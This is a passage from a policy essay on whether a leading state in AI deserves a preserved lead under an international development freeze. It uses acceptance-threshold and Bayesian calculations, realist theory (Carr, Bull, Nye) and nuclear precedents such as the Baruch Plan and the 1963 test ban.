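The most common defence of the gap is that it gives the leader time to stop for safety work, which a company with rivals close behind may feel unable to do. Amodei makes this argument, and the Institute for Progress has quantified it. The institute estimates that the United States has about ten times China's access to AI computing power (80,000 Hours reports 16 times) and that this gives it a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the ratio to well over 100 and add several months. By an American industry estimate, action against distillation could add about seven more, and in the best case the lead might exceed two years. American companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety and security work, and to commercial uses.

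If the leader slows down alone, it can fall behind its original schedule by only as much as its lead before a rival catches up. A leader eight months ahead could halve its pace for 16 months, which would put it eight months behind schedule and level with a rival that had kept up its own pace. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would require a lead of a year or two and would use up all of it.

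A leader that wants time for safety work and also wants to stay ahead must therefore slow its rival down, either by agreement or by withholding chips. But an agreement removes much of the need for a lead. If inspectors can confirm that nobody is exceeding the limit, the leader can spend the whole freeze on safety work, even if its rivals have caught up. The need for time is thus a much weaker reason to write a lead into an agreement than to want one when there is no agreement.

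The leader may still want some protection against cheating, so that a rival could not secretly resume development and overtake it before anyone noticed. How much it needs depends on how good the inspections are. If detection and response together take three months, the leader needs a margin that covers three months of the rival's secret work, which is far less than two years. The trailing state has an equal claim to protection and probably needs it more, because the leader has more chips.

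A lead also doesn't ensure that the leader will be careful. The institute writes only that companies could shift their computing power to safety. An American AI developer faces the most pressure from other American developers, and a larger lead over China would not slow them down. By most estimates, the United States was already more than half a year ahead in late 2026, and President Trump cited protecting that lead as a reason not to slow down. A lead may allow the leader to be careful, but a trailing state would want a commitment that the leader will use it that way.

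It is also unclear how far the United States could extend its lead. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that three years of chip controls failed to create a lasting gap and may have accelerated China's progress. The Institute for Progress agrees that the controls have achieved less than they could, but blames legal sales, smuggling, foreign chip foundries and cloud services. It cites the White House's assertion that Moonshot used the cloud to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The record fits both explanations, since the United States has never closed all these routes at once.

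A much larger lead might be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group attached to Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. A war over Taiwan would harm many countries with no part in the AI race, so the lead would have increased one shared danger while reducing another.

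Safety can therefore justify a gap of a few months as insurance, provided the trailing state gets comparable protection against the leader. But it is hard to see how safety could justify preserving whatever lead exists when the agreement is signed.

### Binding the leader, and Nye's defence of inequality

The leader gives up something in any freeze, because it has to stop the world's most advanced work. Trailing states may answer that the leader loses little while it stays in first place and sells the best models, and that it would restart fastest if it abandoned the freeze. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what would prevent the leader from restarting.

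In the weaker of the two arrangements Finke describes, little besides the damage to its reputation keeps a great power to its word. In the stronger one, each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their development by withholding it. A trailing state has much better reason to rely on the stronger arrangement. The American legislation that Amodei proposed in November would bind companies more firmly than a promise, but Congress could repeal it without any other country's consent. Amodei would also keep the export controls, so China would remain under restrictions it had not agreed to.

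The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had directed nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, wrote the classic defence of unequal restraint, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" (Foreign Policy, 1985). It concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while its other members forgo them. Nye returned to the moral case in a column for the Taipei Times (2005). He argued that countries that valued impartiality and paid attention to consequences could accept unequal possession if the nuclear states kept their weapons only for self-defence and took special steps to make their use less likely. The nuclear states would also have to help preserve the independence of all states instead of building empires, and reduce their arsenals as political circumstances allowed. Nye thought the treaty came close to meeting these conditions.

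In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) still accepted nuclear deterrence only if its aims were limited and states worked to reduce the risk of war now and their reliance on the weapons over time. Applied to AI, his conditions would require the leader to use its stronger models only for defence, guard them against theft and loss of control, refrain from coercing other states, and let the gap shrink as safety permits, which would rule out a permanent lead.

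Nye also answered states that claim a sovereign right to nuclear weapons. He argued that a state could perhaps take the risk if only its own people bore it, but a new nuclear state endangers others, who are entitled to refuse the risk. The same principle applies to the leader in AI. If American development endangers Kenyans, Kenya is entitled to object, whatever China does. The principle therefore supports the demand for a freeze and rules out exempting the leading country.

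The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Nye held that most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty out of self-interest, because they would be less safe if more countries had the bomb and because inspections eased their fear that neighbours would cheat. An AI freeze would give China the same benefit against countries behind it, such as India, but China mainly fears the leader. Nye also argued that the nuclear powers could not simply disarm, because the weapons already existed and an authoritarian state might hide some. But states can still agree that none of them will build AI systems that do not yet exist.

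Nye wrote that if states had debated in 1939 whether the United States should invent the atomic bomb, they might have said that all should have it or none. But if they had known that Hitler's Germany would get it, they might have approved of Roosevelt's decision to build it first. This exception depends on the danger of a particular rival getting ahead. It would have persuaded the countries that Germany threatened, but it would have given Germany no reason to agree.

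In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains what happens when the conditions lapse. She argues that states can tolerate unequal rules as long as the inequality has a principled basis, which for the nonproliferation treaty was the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. She says the treaty lost legitimacy as other states came to see a temporary inequality as permanent. An AI freeze could lose legitimacy in the same way, since treaties seldom specify what would count as success. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when success would bring it to an end. He recommends that the limit run for a fixed period, and that a new organisation be founded at the start to specify the conditions for relaxing the limit after the period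 ends.

### When second place is worth accepting

Suppose a trailing state accepts all five premises. It still has to compare the safety it gains with the position it gives up. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if every state races and *r′* the risk under the freeze, and give catastrophe a value of zero. Let *V* be what racing would bring the state if there were no catastrophe, averaged over its chances of finishing first or second. Let *W* be what second place under the freeze would bring. Racing is then worth (1 − *r*)*V* on average and the freeze (1 − *r′*)*W*, so the state gains by accepting if

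*W* / *V* ≥ (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r′*).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the smallest share of the value of racing that second place must offer. If the freeze leaves a 5 percent risk, the thresholds are:

| Risk if all states race | Second place must be worth at least |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% of what racing would bring |
| 20% | 84% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 6% | 99% |

If racing carries a 20 percent risk, the trailing state can give up almost a sixth of what racing would bring and still be better off. If the risk is 6 percent, it can give up only about 1 percent. A government that values second place at 90 percent of what racing would bring should accept the freeze only if it puts the risk of racing above 14.5 percent. Two governments with the same interests could therefore give opposite answers because they disagree about the risk. The leader has a motive to quote a high figure, so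 the trailing state will want a way to check it.

Passing the threshold shows only that the freeze is better than a race. Suppose the state values racing without catastrophe at 1 and second place under the freeze at 0.85, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in a race and 5 percent under the freeze. The freeze is then worth about 0.81 to the state and racing 0.80, so it should accept the freeze by a narrow margin. But if it values its position under a common ceiling at 0.95, and the ceiling is as safe as the freeze, the ceiling is worth about 0.90. The freeze would be better only if the risk under the ceiling were above 15 percent. To defend the gap to this state on safety grounds, the leader would have to show that letting it catch up would more than triple the risk.

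The formula also applies to the leader. At the same risks, the leader gains from a common ceiling if equality is worth at least 84 percent of what racing would bring it. Equality may be worth less than that to the leader, because it has better prospects in a race than the trailing state. But if it cites a 20 percent risk to persuade others and rejects a common ceiling that is just as safe as the freeze, then either it values its lead at more than 16 percent of what racing would bring it or it does not believe its own figure.

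The calculation puts every outcome short of catastrophe on one scale, although some governments might consider domination by a rival just as bad as catastrophe. Suppose the trailing state sees a 10 percent chance that the leader will use its advantage to dominate it during the freeze, and values that outcome at zero, the same as catastrophe. With a 20 percent risk in a race, second place without domination would then have to be worth 94 percent instead of 84. A promise by the leader not to use its AI against others could matter as much to this state as the safety terms, if the state had reason to believe it.

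The risk under the freeze must also include the risk after it ends. If the states resume the race three years later with nothing learned, they have mostly postponed the danger. The formula also compares a race by all with a freeze by all, but a state may prefer to continue while the others stop. China could hardly expect the others to stay stopped, because its refusal would probably end the freeze. A small country might gain from the freeze and still have little reason to give up anything for it, because its refusal would barely change the risk.

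The formula also omits fairness. A government may reject terms that would leave it better off than no agreement, because it finds them humiliating or expects to negotiate again. If it settles for 85 percent when 95 percent was possible at the same risk, the leader has little reason to offer more next time.

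## The reply that leaders always call their advantage common security

A trailing state needs an estimate of the risk to use this formula. Much of its evidence will come from the leader, whose companies see the faults of the most capable systems first. Critics reply that the leader's word deserves little trust, because strong states have always presented arrangements that favour them as security for everyone, and an AI freeze would be another example.

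### Carr and the harmony of interests

The British diplomat and historian E. H. Carr gave this suspicion its classic form in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), a book about why the peace after the First World War had failed. He partly blamed a doctrine he called the harmony of interests, which held that whatever is good for each member of a community is also good for the whole. The doctrine came from economics, where Adam Smith's followers taught that people who pursue their own gain enrich society. British statesmen of the nineteenth century applied it to nations and argued that free trade benefited everyone. Free trade suited Britain especially well because its factories could undersell most others, and countries trying to build their own industries were less convinced.

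After 1918, appeals to peace played the same role. Domsalla's *The Twenty Years' Crisis Precis* records Carr's view that the common interest in peace hid a disagreement. Some nations wanted to keep the existing order without fighting, while others wanted to change it without fighting. A general appeal to peace helped the nations that were satisfied with that order. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* (2009) credits Carr with explaining why the dissatisfied powers saw little harmony between their interests and those of the victors. Carr also described the League of Nations as "perverted into a tool of the satisfied Powers" (quoted in *Edward Hallett Carr*).

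According to Domsalla, Carr called the harmony of interests a device "invoked, in perfect sincerity, by privileged groups" to justify their position. A British minister who benefited from the peace settlement could honestly believe that the world needed it. Appeals to safety could work the same way in AI. Every government wants to avoid a catastrophe, but the leader would like to keep its lead while doing so, and the trailing state would like to catch up first.

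### What naming a threat permits

Carr explained how a leader can come to believe its own case. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitization theory, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde examined what a government gains by making such a case. They argue that a problem becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or something else that the audience values. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) warns that these measures can be excessive and escape legal and political control.

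World Trade Organization rules, for example, forbid most export bans, but in some circumstances a member may impose one that it considers necessary for its essential security. A ban on selling chips is therefore much easier to defend as a security measure than as help for domestic companies. A warning that AI threatens humanity can justify even more, because almost any other interest looks small beside human survival.

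However, Amodei's essay can be an act of securitization and still describe a real threat. Buzan and his colleagues studied how a threat gains acceptance and left open whether it was real. An official who correctly warns of a flood and orders a town to evacuate also cites a threat to survival to justify an exceptional measure.

The theory is more useful on the role of the audience. E-International Relations explains that presenting something as an existential threat fails if the intended audience rejects the claim. In September 2026 several of Amodei's competitors accepted his warning, while Washington and Beijing rejected the slowdown. An agreed freeze would need the trailing state's acceptance. But a leader can impose export controls by persuading only its own legislators, companies and allies to withhold chips, so an exceptional measure may fall on people whom the leader never had to convince.

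### Bull on order kept by great powers

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who ran the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit in the mid-1960s, thought that great powers provided a real service by keeping international order. His essay "Order vs Justice in International Society" (1971), reprinted in the memorial volume *Remembering Hedley*, describes how they do this by dominating their own regions and preserving a balance among themselves, "at the price of systematic injustice" to smaller states. He also observed that states tend to bend universal ideologies to serve their own interests.

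Bull applied this view to arms control. In a 1974 address that Robert O'Neill summarises in *Remembering Hedley*, he argued that the first few states to develop nuclear weapons could not expect to keep them to themselves forever. They could slow the spread, but only if they gave the weapons a smaller place in their own policies, which he thought unlikely.

Bull defined international order as the minimum that any states need to coexist, such as limits on violence, governments keeping their promises, and respect for each other's jurisdiction. He distinguished this from the order that the West, or any other group, prefers. Preventing an AI catastrophe is part of that minimum, but keeping a particular country in first place reflects the order that some group prefers. A leader that asks for both in one document should have to argue for each separately.

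### Three claims in one accusation

The experts Qi interviewed for Global Times on 16 September 2026 made the current version of this accusation. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst, said that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". He thought American companies had become nervous as they watched Chinese models improve, and that none of them would really slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a packaged narrative that protects capital. He said it gave companies a face-saving excuse, because their huge investments had not yet bought them an overwhelming edge.

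These remarks combine three different claims. Li claims that the leader does not believe its own warning. Ma's remark about nervousness also fits a leader that is sincere but biased, as Carr would have expected. The article as a whole presents American policy as an effort to preserve hegemony, whatever reasons Americans give, which would make their sincerity irrelevant. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

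### Whether the leader means it

Some of Amodei's critics at home reject the charge of insincerity. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considers him mostly honest and notes that he was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any. He thinks the chief executive of a company that needs to make money can also care about other things. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much more hostile to the plan but also believes the concern is genuine, although not strong enough to make Amodei delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

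Neither writer can settle the matter for Beijing. A trailing state would be signing with the American government, so a company head's honesty is weak evidence of a president's motives. The trailing state has to rely mostly on what the leading state says, and Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give those statements.

The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Here the hypothesis is that the leader is sincere, meaning that it believes a catastrophe is likely enough to require the freeze. The evidence is that it talks about safety. The updated probability is the share of all safety talk that comes from sincere leaders. With *S* for "the leader is sincere" and *T* for "the leader talks about safety", the rule is

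P(*S* | *T*) = P(*T* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*T* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*T* | not *S*) P(not *S*)].

Suppose the trailing state starts with a 20 percent belief that the leader is sincere. It expects a sincere leader to talk about safety 90 percent of the time, since a few might keep quiet to avoid alarm. It expects an insincere one to do so 80 percent of the time, because safety makes good cover. Then

P(*S* | *T*) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22.

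Out of 100 such leaders, 20 would be sincere. Of those, 18 would talk about safety, as would 64 of the 80 insincere ones. Only 18 of the 82 leaders who talk about safety would therefore be sincere, so hearing a leader do so raises a government's estimate of the chance that the leader is sincere from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

Ten statements of this kind would raise the probability that the leader is sincere to about 45 percent if each were independent evidence, but ten speeches from one government are closer to a single statement made ten times. Silence would be more informative, since on the same figures a leader that never mentioned safety would have only an 11 percent chance of being sincere.

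Weak evidence also leaves people roughly where they started. A reader who was 80 percent sure of the leader's sincerity would be 82 percent sure after hearing the same words. Karpf noticed this in the reception of Amodei's essay, which he thinks nobody can read neutrally. People who already trusted Amodei saw responsible leadership in it, while people who thought him a huckster saw more hucksterism. Better writing would not have brought them together. Both groups would respond to something that an insincere leader would be much less likely to do, such as accepting a restraint that hurts its own interests.

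The low figure concerns the leader's motives, though, not the danger. In 1986 the American company DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on these chemicals. Some Europeans suspected that American firms wanted to clear the market for their own substitutes. Whatever DuPont's motives were, CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and a government that refused to limit them because it distrusted DuPont would have made a mistake.

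### Whether the leader is biased

Proving that leaders are sincere would not answer Carr's argument, because he already took privileged groups to be sincere. Karpf argues similarly against Amodei. He grants that Amodei means well but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require every company to use the tests and audits that Anthropic has already adopted. Karpf also expects such proposals to change once they hinder Anthropic.

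Britain's proposal to abolish submarines, made at the Washington naval conference in 1921, shows how this kind of bias works. German submarines had drowned thousands of merchant sailors in the First World War, and British horror at them was real. But Britain also had a great surface fleet that submarines threatened. France could not match that fleet and refused to give up a weapon that suited a weaker navy. The French were right that abolition would favour Britain, but the harm the British feared was also real, and submarines killed tens of thousands more merchant sailors in the Second World War.

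Bias of this kind is a reason to check a proposal rather than reject it. A patient whose surgeon earns money from operations should get a second opinion but shouldn't conclude that the tumour is imaginary, because the surgeon is more likely to overlook a cheaper treatment than to invent a tumour. Similarly, a leader is probably more reliable when it reports that its systems are hard to control than when it concludes that the remedy must keep it ahead. Reporting the problem is embarrassing for a company that sells those systems, although a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also work as advertising.

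The trailing state should therefore be most suspicious of the size of the gap. It can ask whether a sincere leader would have chosen the same remedy from second place. Amodei's request for tighter chip controls fails this test, since few states in second place would ask for a rule that cut off their own supply of chips. His proposal for outside evaluators does better, because a trailing state could want evaluators in American companies for its own protection.

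Carr himself warned against relying on suspicion alone. The National Interest's *E.H. Carr* quotes his view that exposing the interests of the privileged is a valuable service, but that pure realism offers "nothing but a naked struggle for power". He thought that people must replace a discredited ideal with a new one, which will one day face the same criticism. His own judgement illustrates the risk. The first edition of his book praised the negotiations behind the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, as the nearest recent approach to peaceful change. He saw that British and French talk of peace served those countries' interests, but he underestimated the danger from Germany.

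### Domination by an honest leader

The remaining claim is the strongest, because even complete proof of the leader's good faith would not answer it. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being exposed to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. A trailing state that has accepted a lead-preserving freeze depends in a similar way on how the leader chooses to use its stronger AI, even if the leader is sincere about the risk of catastrophe.

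The leader's good faith might also not last as long as the freeze. An American president serves four years at a time and a freeze might last ten, so the next president could inherit the lead without sharing the concern that justified the freeze. Even a leading country that stayed honest would have to decide when the freeze could safely end. Carr's argument applies to that decision too, because the country could easily believe, year after year, that the world was not quite ready.

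A credible warning affects the acceptance threshold only by changing the trailing state's estimate of the risk of racing. Domination lowers *W*, the value of second place. Suppose a government fears domination enough to value second place at 70 percent of what racing would bring it, barring catastrophe, and the freeze leaves a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. The government should accept only if it puts the risk of racing at 33.5 percent or more. If the leader sincerely estimates that risk at 20 percent and the trailing state fully accepts the estimate, the trailing state should still refuse the freeze.

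But even if leaders always call their advantage common security, that does not show that every freeze preserving it is unacceptable. The leader is ahead with or without a freeze, so a state that refuses one keeps only the chance of catching up. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, the freeze would be worth accepting even from a leader that nobody trusts.

Bull (1963), discussing that year's nuclear test ban in *Bombs and Balances*, bluntly stated the leaders' best answer, which is that in an imperfect world any order must be someone's order, and any order is better than none. He expected this to persuade much of the world, but not the states to which the leaders addressed it. In 1971 he qualified this argument, writing that justice requires some order to exist first, but it does not follow that order should win every dispute, and a strong order can survive considerable change in the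 name of justice.

A better answer is to reduce the domination. Carr thought that those who profit most from an order can keep it in the long run only by making enough concessions to the rest. He also thought a new order would need a leadership that others accepted as tolerant, or at least as better than any practicable alternative. Bull considered a policy of "nuclear self-denial", in which nuclear-armed states would draw as little advantage from their weapons as possible. He thought it could narrow the gap but not close it, because a nation's overwhelming power will influence its dealings with others. The same would be true of a leader that promised never to exploit its AI.

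### Whether leaders always do it

Leaders do not always call their advantage common security. President Trump defended the American lead as good for the United States, not as common security. Leaders have also applied common rules against their own side. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, President Eisenhower insisted that the United Nations' ban on the use of force covered America's allies too. Bull gives this example in the essay reprinted in *Remembering Hedley*.

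A determined critic can explain such cases away by pointing out, for example, that Eisenhower had reason to fear the attack would drive Arab countries towards Moscow. But if every possible action by a leader counts as a bid for advantage, the accusation no longer depends on what the leader does. The experts in Qi's article come close to this when they find the same wish to contain China behind both the call to slow down and the refusal to do so. If a call to slow down makes that motive more likely, the absence of one must make it less likely. The experts would have a stronger case if they pointed to what the two American camps have in common, such as their stated wish to stay ahead of China.

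The historical record is also a biased sample. Powerful states can usually block limits that would hurt them, so the limits that come into force tend to be ones they accept. Treaties would therefore often favour the leader even if every leader had been sincere and every danger real. The record supports the more modest claim that states often present their own advantage as the common good, which is a fair reason for a trailing state to start with a belief as low as 20 percent. Bull similarly said in lectures in 1983 that others rightly suspect states that claim to act for the whole international community.

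### What a trailing state gains by crying foul

Bull's remark applied to all states, including weak ones. A trailing state that calls a freeze a trick can keep developing AI without appearing reckless. It can also win sympathy from other countries that are behind and perhaps a better offer from the leader. If its laboratories are careless, the accusation draws attention away from them.

The complaints about the test ban that Bull reported came from states with such interests. China and France argued that the ban would consolidate the superiority of the established nuclear powers, and Bull agreed that it challenged their ambitions. But President de Gaulle proposed to begin instead by abolishing the missiles and aircraft that deliver nuclear weapons, in which France was conspicuously weak. Bull compared the position of China and France to that of Germany and Italy between the wars, which had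 also complained, with some reason, of an order weighted against them, but planned to replace it with something far worse.

Weaker states can also disguise their motives. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, it called the test peaceful and cited economic benefits. According to O'Neill, Bull thought the economic reason contemptible but considered security a perfectly respectable aim for India.

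Language meant to expose self-interest can also be used to discredit opponents. *The Myth of the First Great Debate*, an article on the history of international relations as a subject, argues that the "utopian" school Carr attacked never existed as a coherent group, and that the label was a clever way to discredit a range of ideas he disliked. "Hegemony" can be used the same way in an argument about AI if it lets the speaker avoid discussing whether the systems are dangerous.

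A third country, such as Kenya, therefore has to discount the accusation as well as the warning. Suppose Kenya thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a proposed freeze is a trick. It expects China to call the freeze a trick 95 percent of the time if that is true, and 80 percent of the time if it is false. China's accusation should then raise Kenya's estimate only from 50 percent to about 54 percent.

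China could give Kenya better evidence by naming the limit it would accept. A government that rejects a permanent gap but offers to sign a common ceiling, with inspections of its own data centres, is objecting to the inequality, whereas one that rejects every limit may simply want to keep building. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese institute for international trade, told Qi that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate. Neither he nor the other two experts in the article proposed a limit for China.

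## Four nuclear cases that test both sides

The Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 accused the leading nuclear powers of protecting a monopoly, and each named a limit it said it would accept. Both were building a bomb at the time. India later made similar charges against the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the comprehensive test ban. In each dispute, it matters whether the danger was shared, what the leader gave up, what the objectors said and what happened next.

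### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, set out the terms in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and would license and inspect the rest. A country that broke the rules could not use a Security Council veto to escape punishment.

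Baruch said there was no adequate defence against the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI and other technologies, reports that many people shared his fear and expected atomic weapons to wipe out cities in any future major war. But an atomic bomb harms people only when someone uses it, and in 1946 only the United States could use one. An American war plan from that January listed 17 Soviet cities as targets. The immediate danger for Stalin was the American lead. Officials in Washington were not very afraid of a Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said it was twenty years away.

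The dispute was about the order of events. Under Baruch's terms, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole control system was working effectively. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks, so the Soviet Union would reveal its deposits while the United States was still adding to its arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then abandon the process with little to lose.

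Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, said much the same. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He complained that the United States was asking to see both, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". Truman dismissed him in September 1946, after Wallace publicly criticised his policy towards the Soviet Union.

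Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko reversed Baruch's order with his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which would have banned atomic weapons first. States would destroy their stocks within three months and, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, pass laws within six months to punish violations. The Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own.

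Each government was asking the other to take the risky step first, and each had reason to refuse. Inspectors in the Soviet Union could have shown American bombers where to strike, and generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep Moscow from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Americans, for their part, had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and disclosing that number would have weakened their position.

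In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan at the UN as a device for keeping the American monopoly. On 30 December the Commission nevertheless approved a report containing Baruch's main proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946), Gromyko again demanded a ban on the weapons as the first step, while Brazil, Egypt and other countries without the bomb gave their support. These countries were willing to let the Americans keep their bombs during the transition. But the plan needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. It went no further.

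Molotov had a point. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes Baruch as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted. Historians largely conclude that he did not try harder for a deal because he preferred no agreement to further concessions and expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

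Yet the Soviet counterproposal was no more sincere. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. He wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, so it made sense to attack their plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the negotiations would probably have failed even if both governments had made policy more competently.

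*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, is a little unfair in describing the American offer as a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually. Baruch wanted the treaty's charter to fix the stages, or at least the means of moving from one to the next, and the American monopoly would have ended with the last one. He also wanted to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles around the world. The experts who drafted the report behind his plan had recommended this so that no country would be left with most of the facilities if the system collapsed. In that respect, the plan treated the trailing states better than a lead-preserving freeze would, because it tried to limit the leader's advantage in a breakout.

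### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The test ban is the closest parallel to an AI freeze, because the danger came from developing the weapons, even if no one used them in war. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. By the early 1960s, scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and tests had almost doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere. The added risk to any one person was small, but it reached people in countries that had never built a bomb.

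On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said. Like Nixon's later renunciation of biological weapons and Gorbachev's halt to testing, the pledge bound the leader before any other state had signed an agreement. The United States did not give up much, since it had completed a long series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could continue testing underground.

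Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The American and British envoys said they would prefer to ban all tests, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department. But Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. The Americans doubted they could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without inspectors, whereas aircraft outside Soviet territory could collect debris from an atmospheric test. The three governments therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left underground testing legal.

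This exemption had a technical reason and also suited the leaders. Kennedy promised his generals an active programme of underground tests to win their support. The United States gave up a dangerous and unpopular way of testing but kept improving its weapons. The Arms Control Association counts more US tests in the ten years after the treaty than in the ten years before it.

The terms were much harder on China. It had been working on a bomb since 1955 and was preparing its first test, on a tower in the Xinjiang desert. The treaty would have forbidden that test, and China did not manage an underground one until 1969. Before the signing, Beijing sent Moscow memoranda warning it not to accept obligations on China's behalf, according to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. On 31 July 1963 China denounced the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". Taiwan Today, published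 by Beijing's rival government, quoted the same words as evidence that the Chinese position was irrational.

Premier Zhou Enlai sent China's counterproposals to heads of government on 2 August in a letter printed in Peking Review (1963). All countries would promise to destroy their nuclear weapons. As first steps, they would dismantle every military base on foreign soil, create nuclear-free zones, stop trading in weapons and weapons data, and end all tests, including those underground.

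The last of these steps would have removed the inequality in the treaty, and China would have looked more sincere if it had offered to sign a separate agreement on that step and admit inspectors. Instead, China included it in a package that required the United States to close all its foreign bases. The package had no chance of being accepted, so China risked nothing by proposing it. A trailing state's counterproposal is therefore good evidence of its motives only if the leader could plausibly agree to it.

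China also accused the United States and the Soviet Union of colluding to keep it from getting the bomb. On 15 August the State Department called this propaganda meant to hide China's isolation, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. But American documents released decades later show that China was partly right. On the day the Moscow talks opened, Kennedy had told his envoy to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev showed no interest. Keeping China from getting the bomb was therefore one American motive, although the fallout was real and the Soviet Union had not joined a plot.

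Most states without the bomb did not follow China. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a summary from atomicarchive.com, 116 countries signed, including India, Israel, Brazil and Pakistan. Another record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive shows that China had asked Pakistan not to sign, or to attach conditions if it had to. On 12 August 1963 China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, was still urging Pakistan's ambassador to help expose the treaty as a fraud. Three weeks later, Zhou met a delegation from Kenya, which was about to become independent. He argued that the treaty would let the large nuclear countries blackmail those without nuclear weapons, according to the archive's summary of *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). Kenya later joined the treaty.

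The acceptance threshold helps explain the split. A country with no plans to test gave up almost nothing by signing, so even a small reduction in fallout was worth having. China would have had to give up, or at least postpone, a bomb it thought it needed against the United States. NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reported the Soviet government's reply that two or three bombs would not solve China's problem and would exhaust its economy. This offered China little reassurance, since the Soviet Union had thousands of bombs itself.

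China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, it repeated the charge of fraud and noted that the Americans had carried out several dozen underground tests since the treaty. It complained of the nuclear powers: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." It also promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for a world summit to abolish them.

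The ban reduced the shared danger. Carbon-14 in the air began to fall soon after the three largest testing powers stopped exploding bombs in the atmosphere. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980, exposing people in other countries to fallout in order to catch up. China was right that the treaty favoured the nuclear powers, but its tests still harmed people who were not involved in the dispute.

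### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the inequality explicit. It reserves nuclear weapons for countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could never qualify.

Much of the danger was shared, because every additional nuclear state raised the chance of an accident or a war whose effects would spread. Ireland, which had no bomb and no plan to build one, was the first to campaign for a non-proliferation treaty. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine countries have them. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building the bomb.

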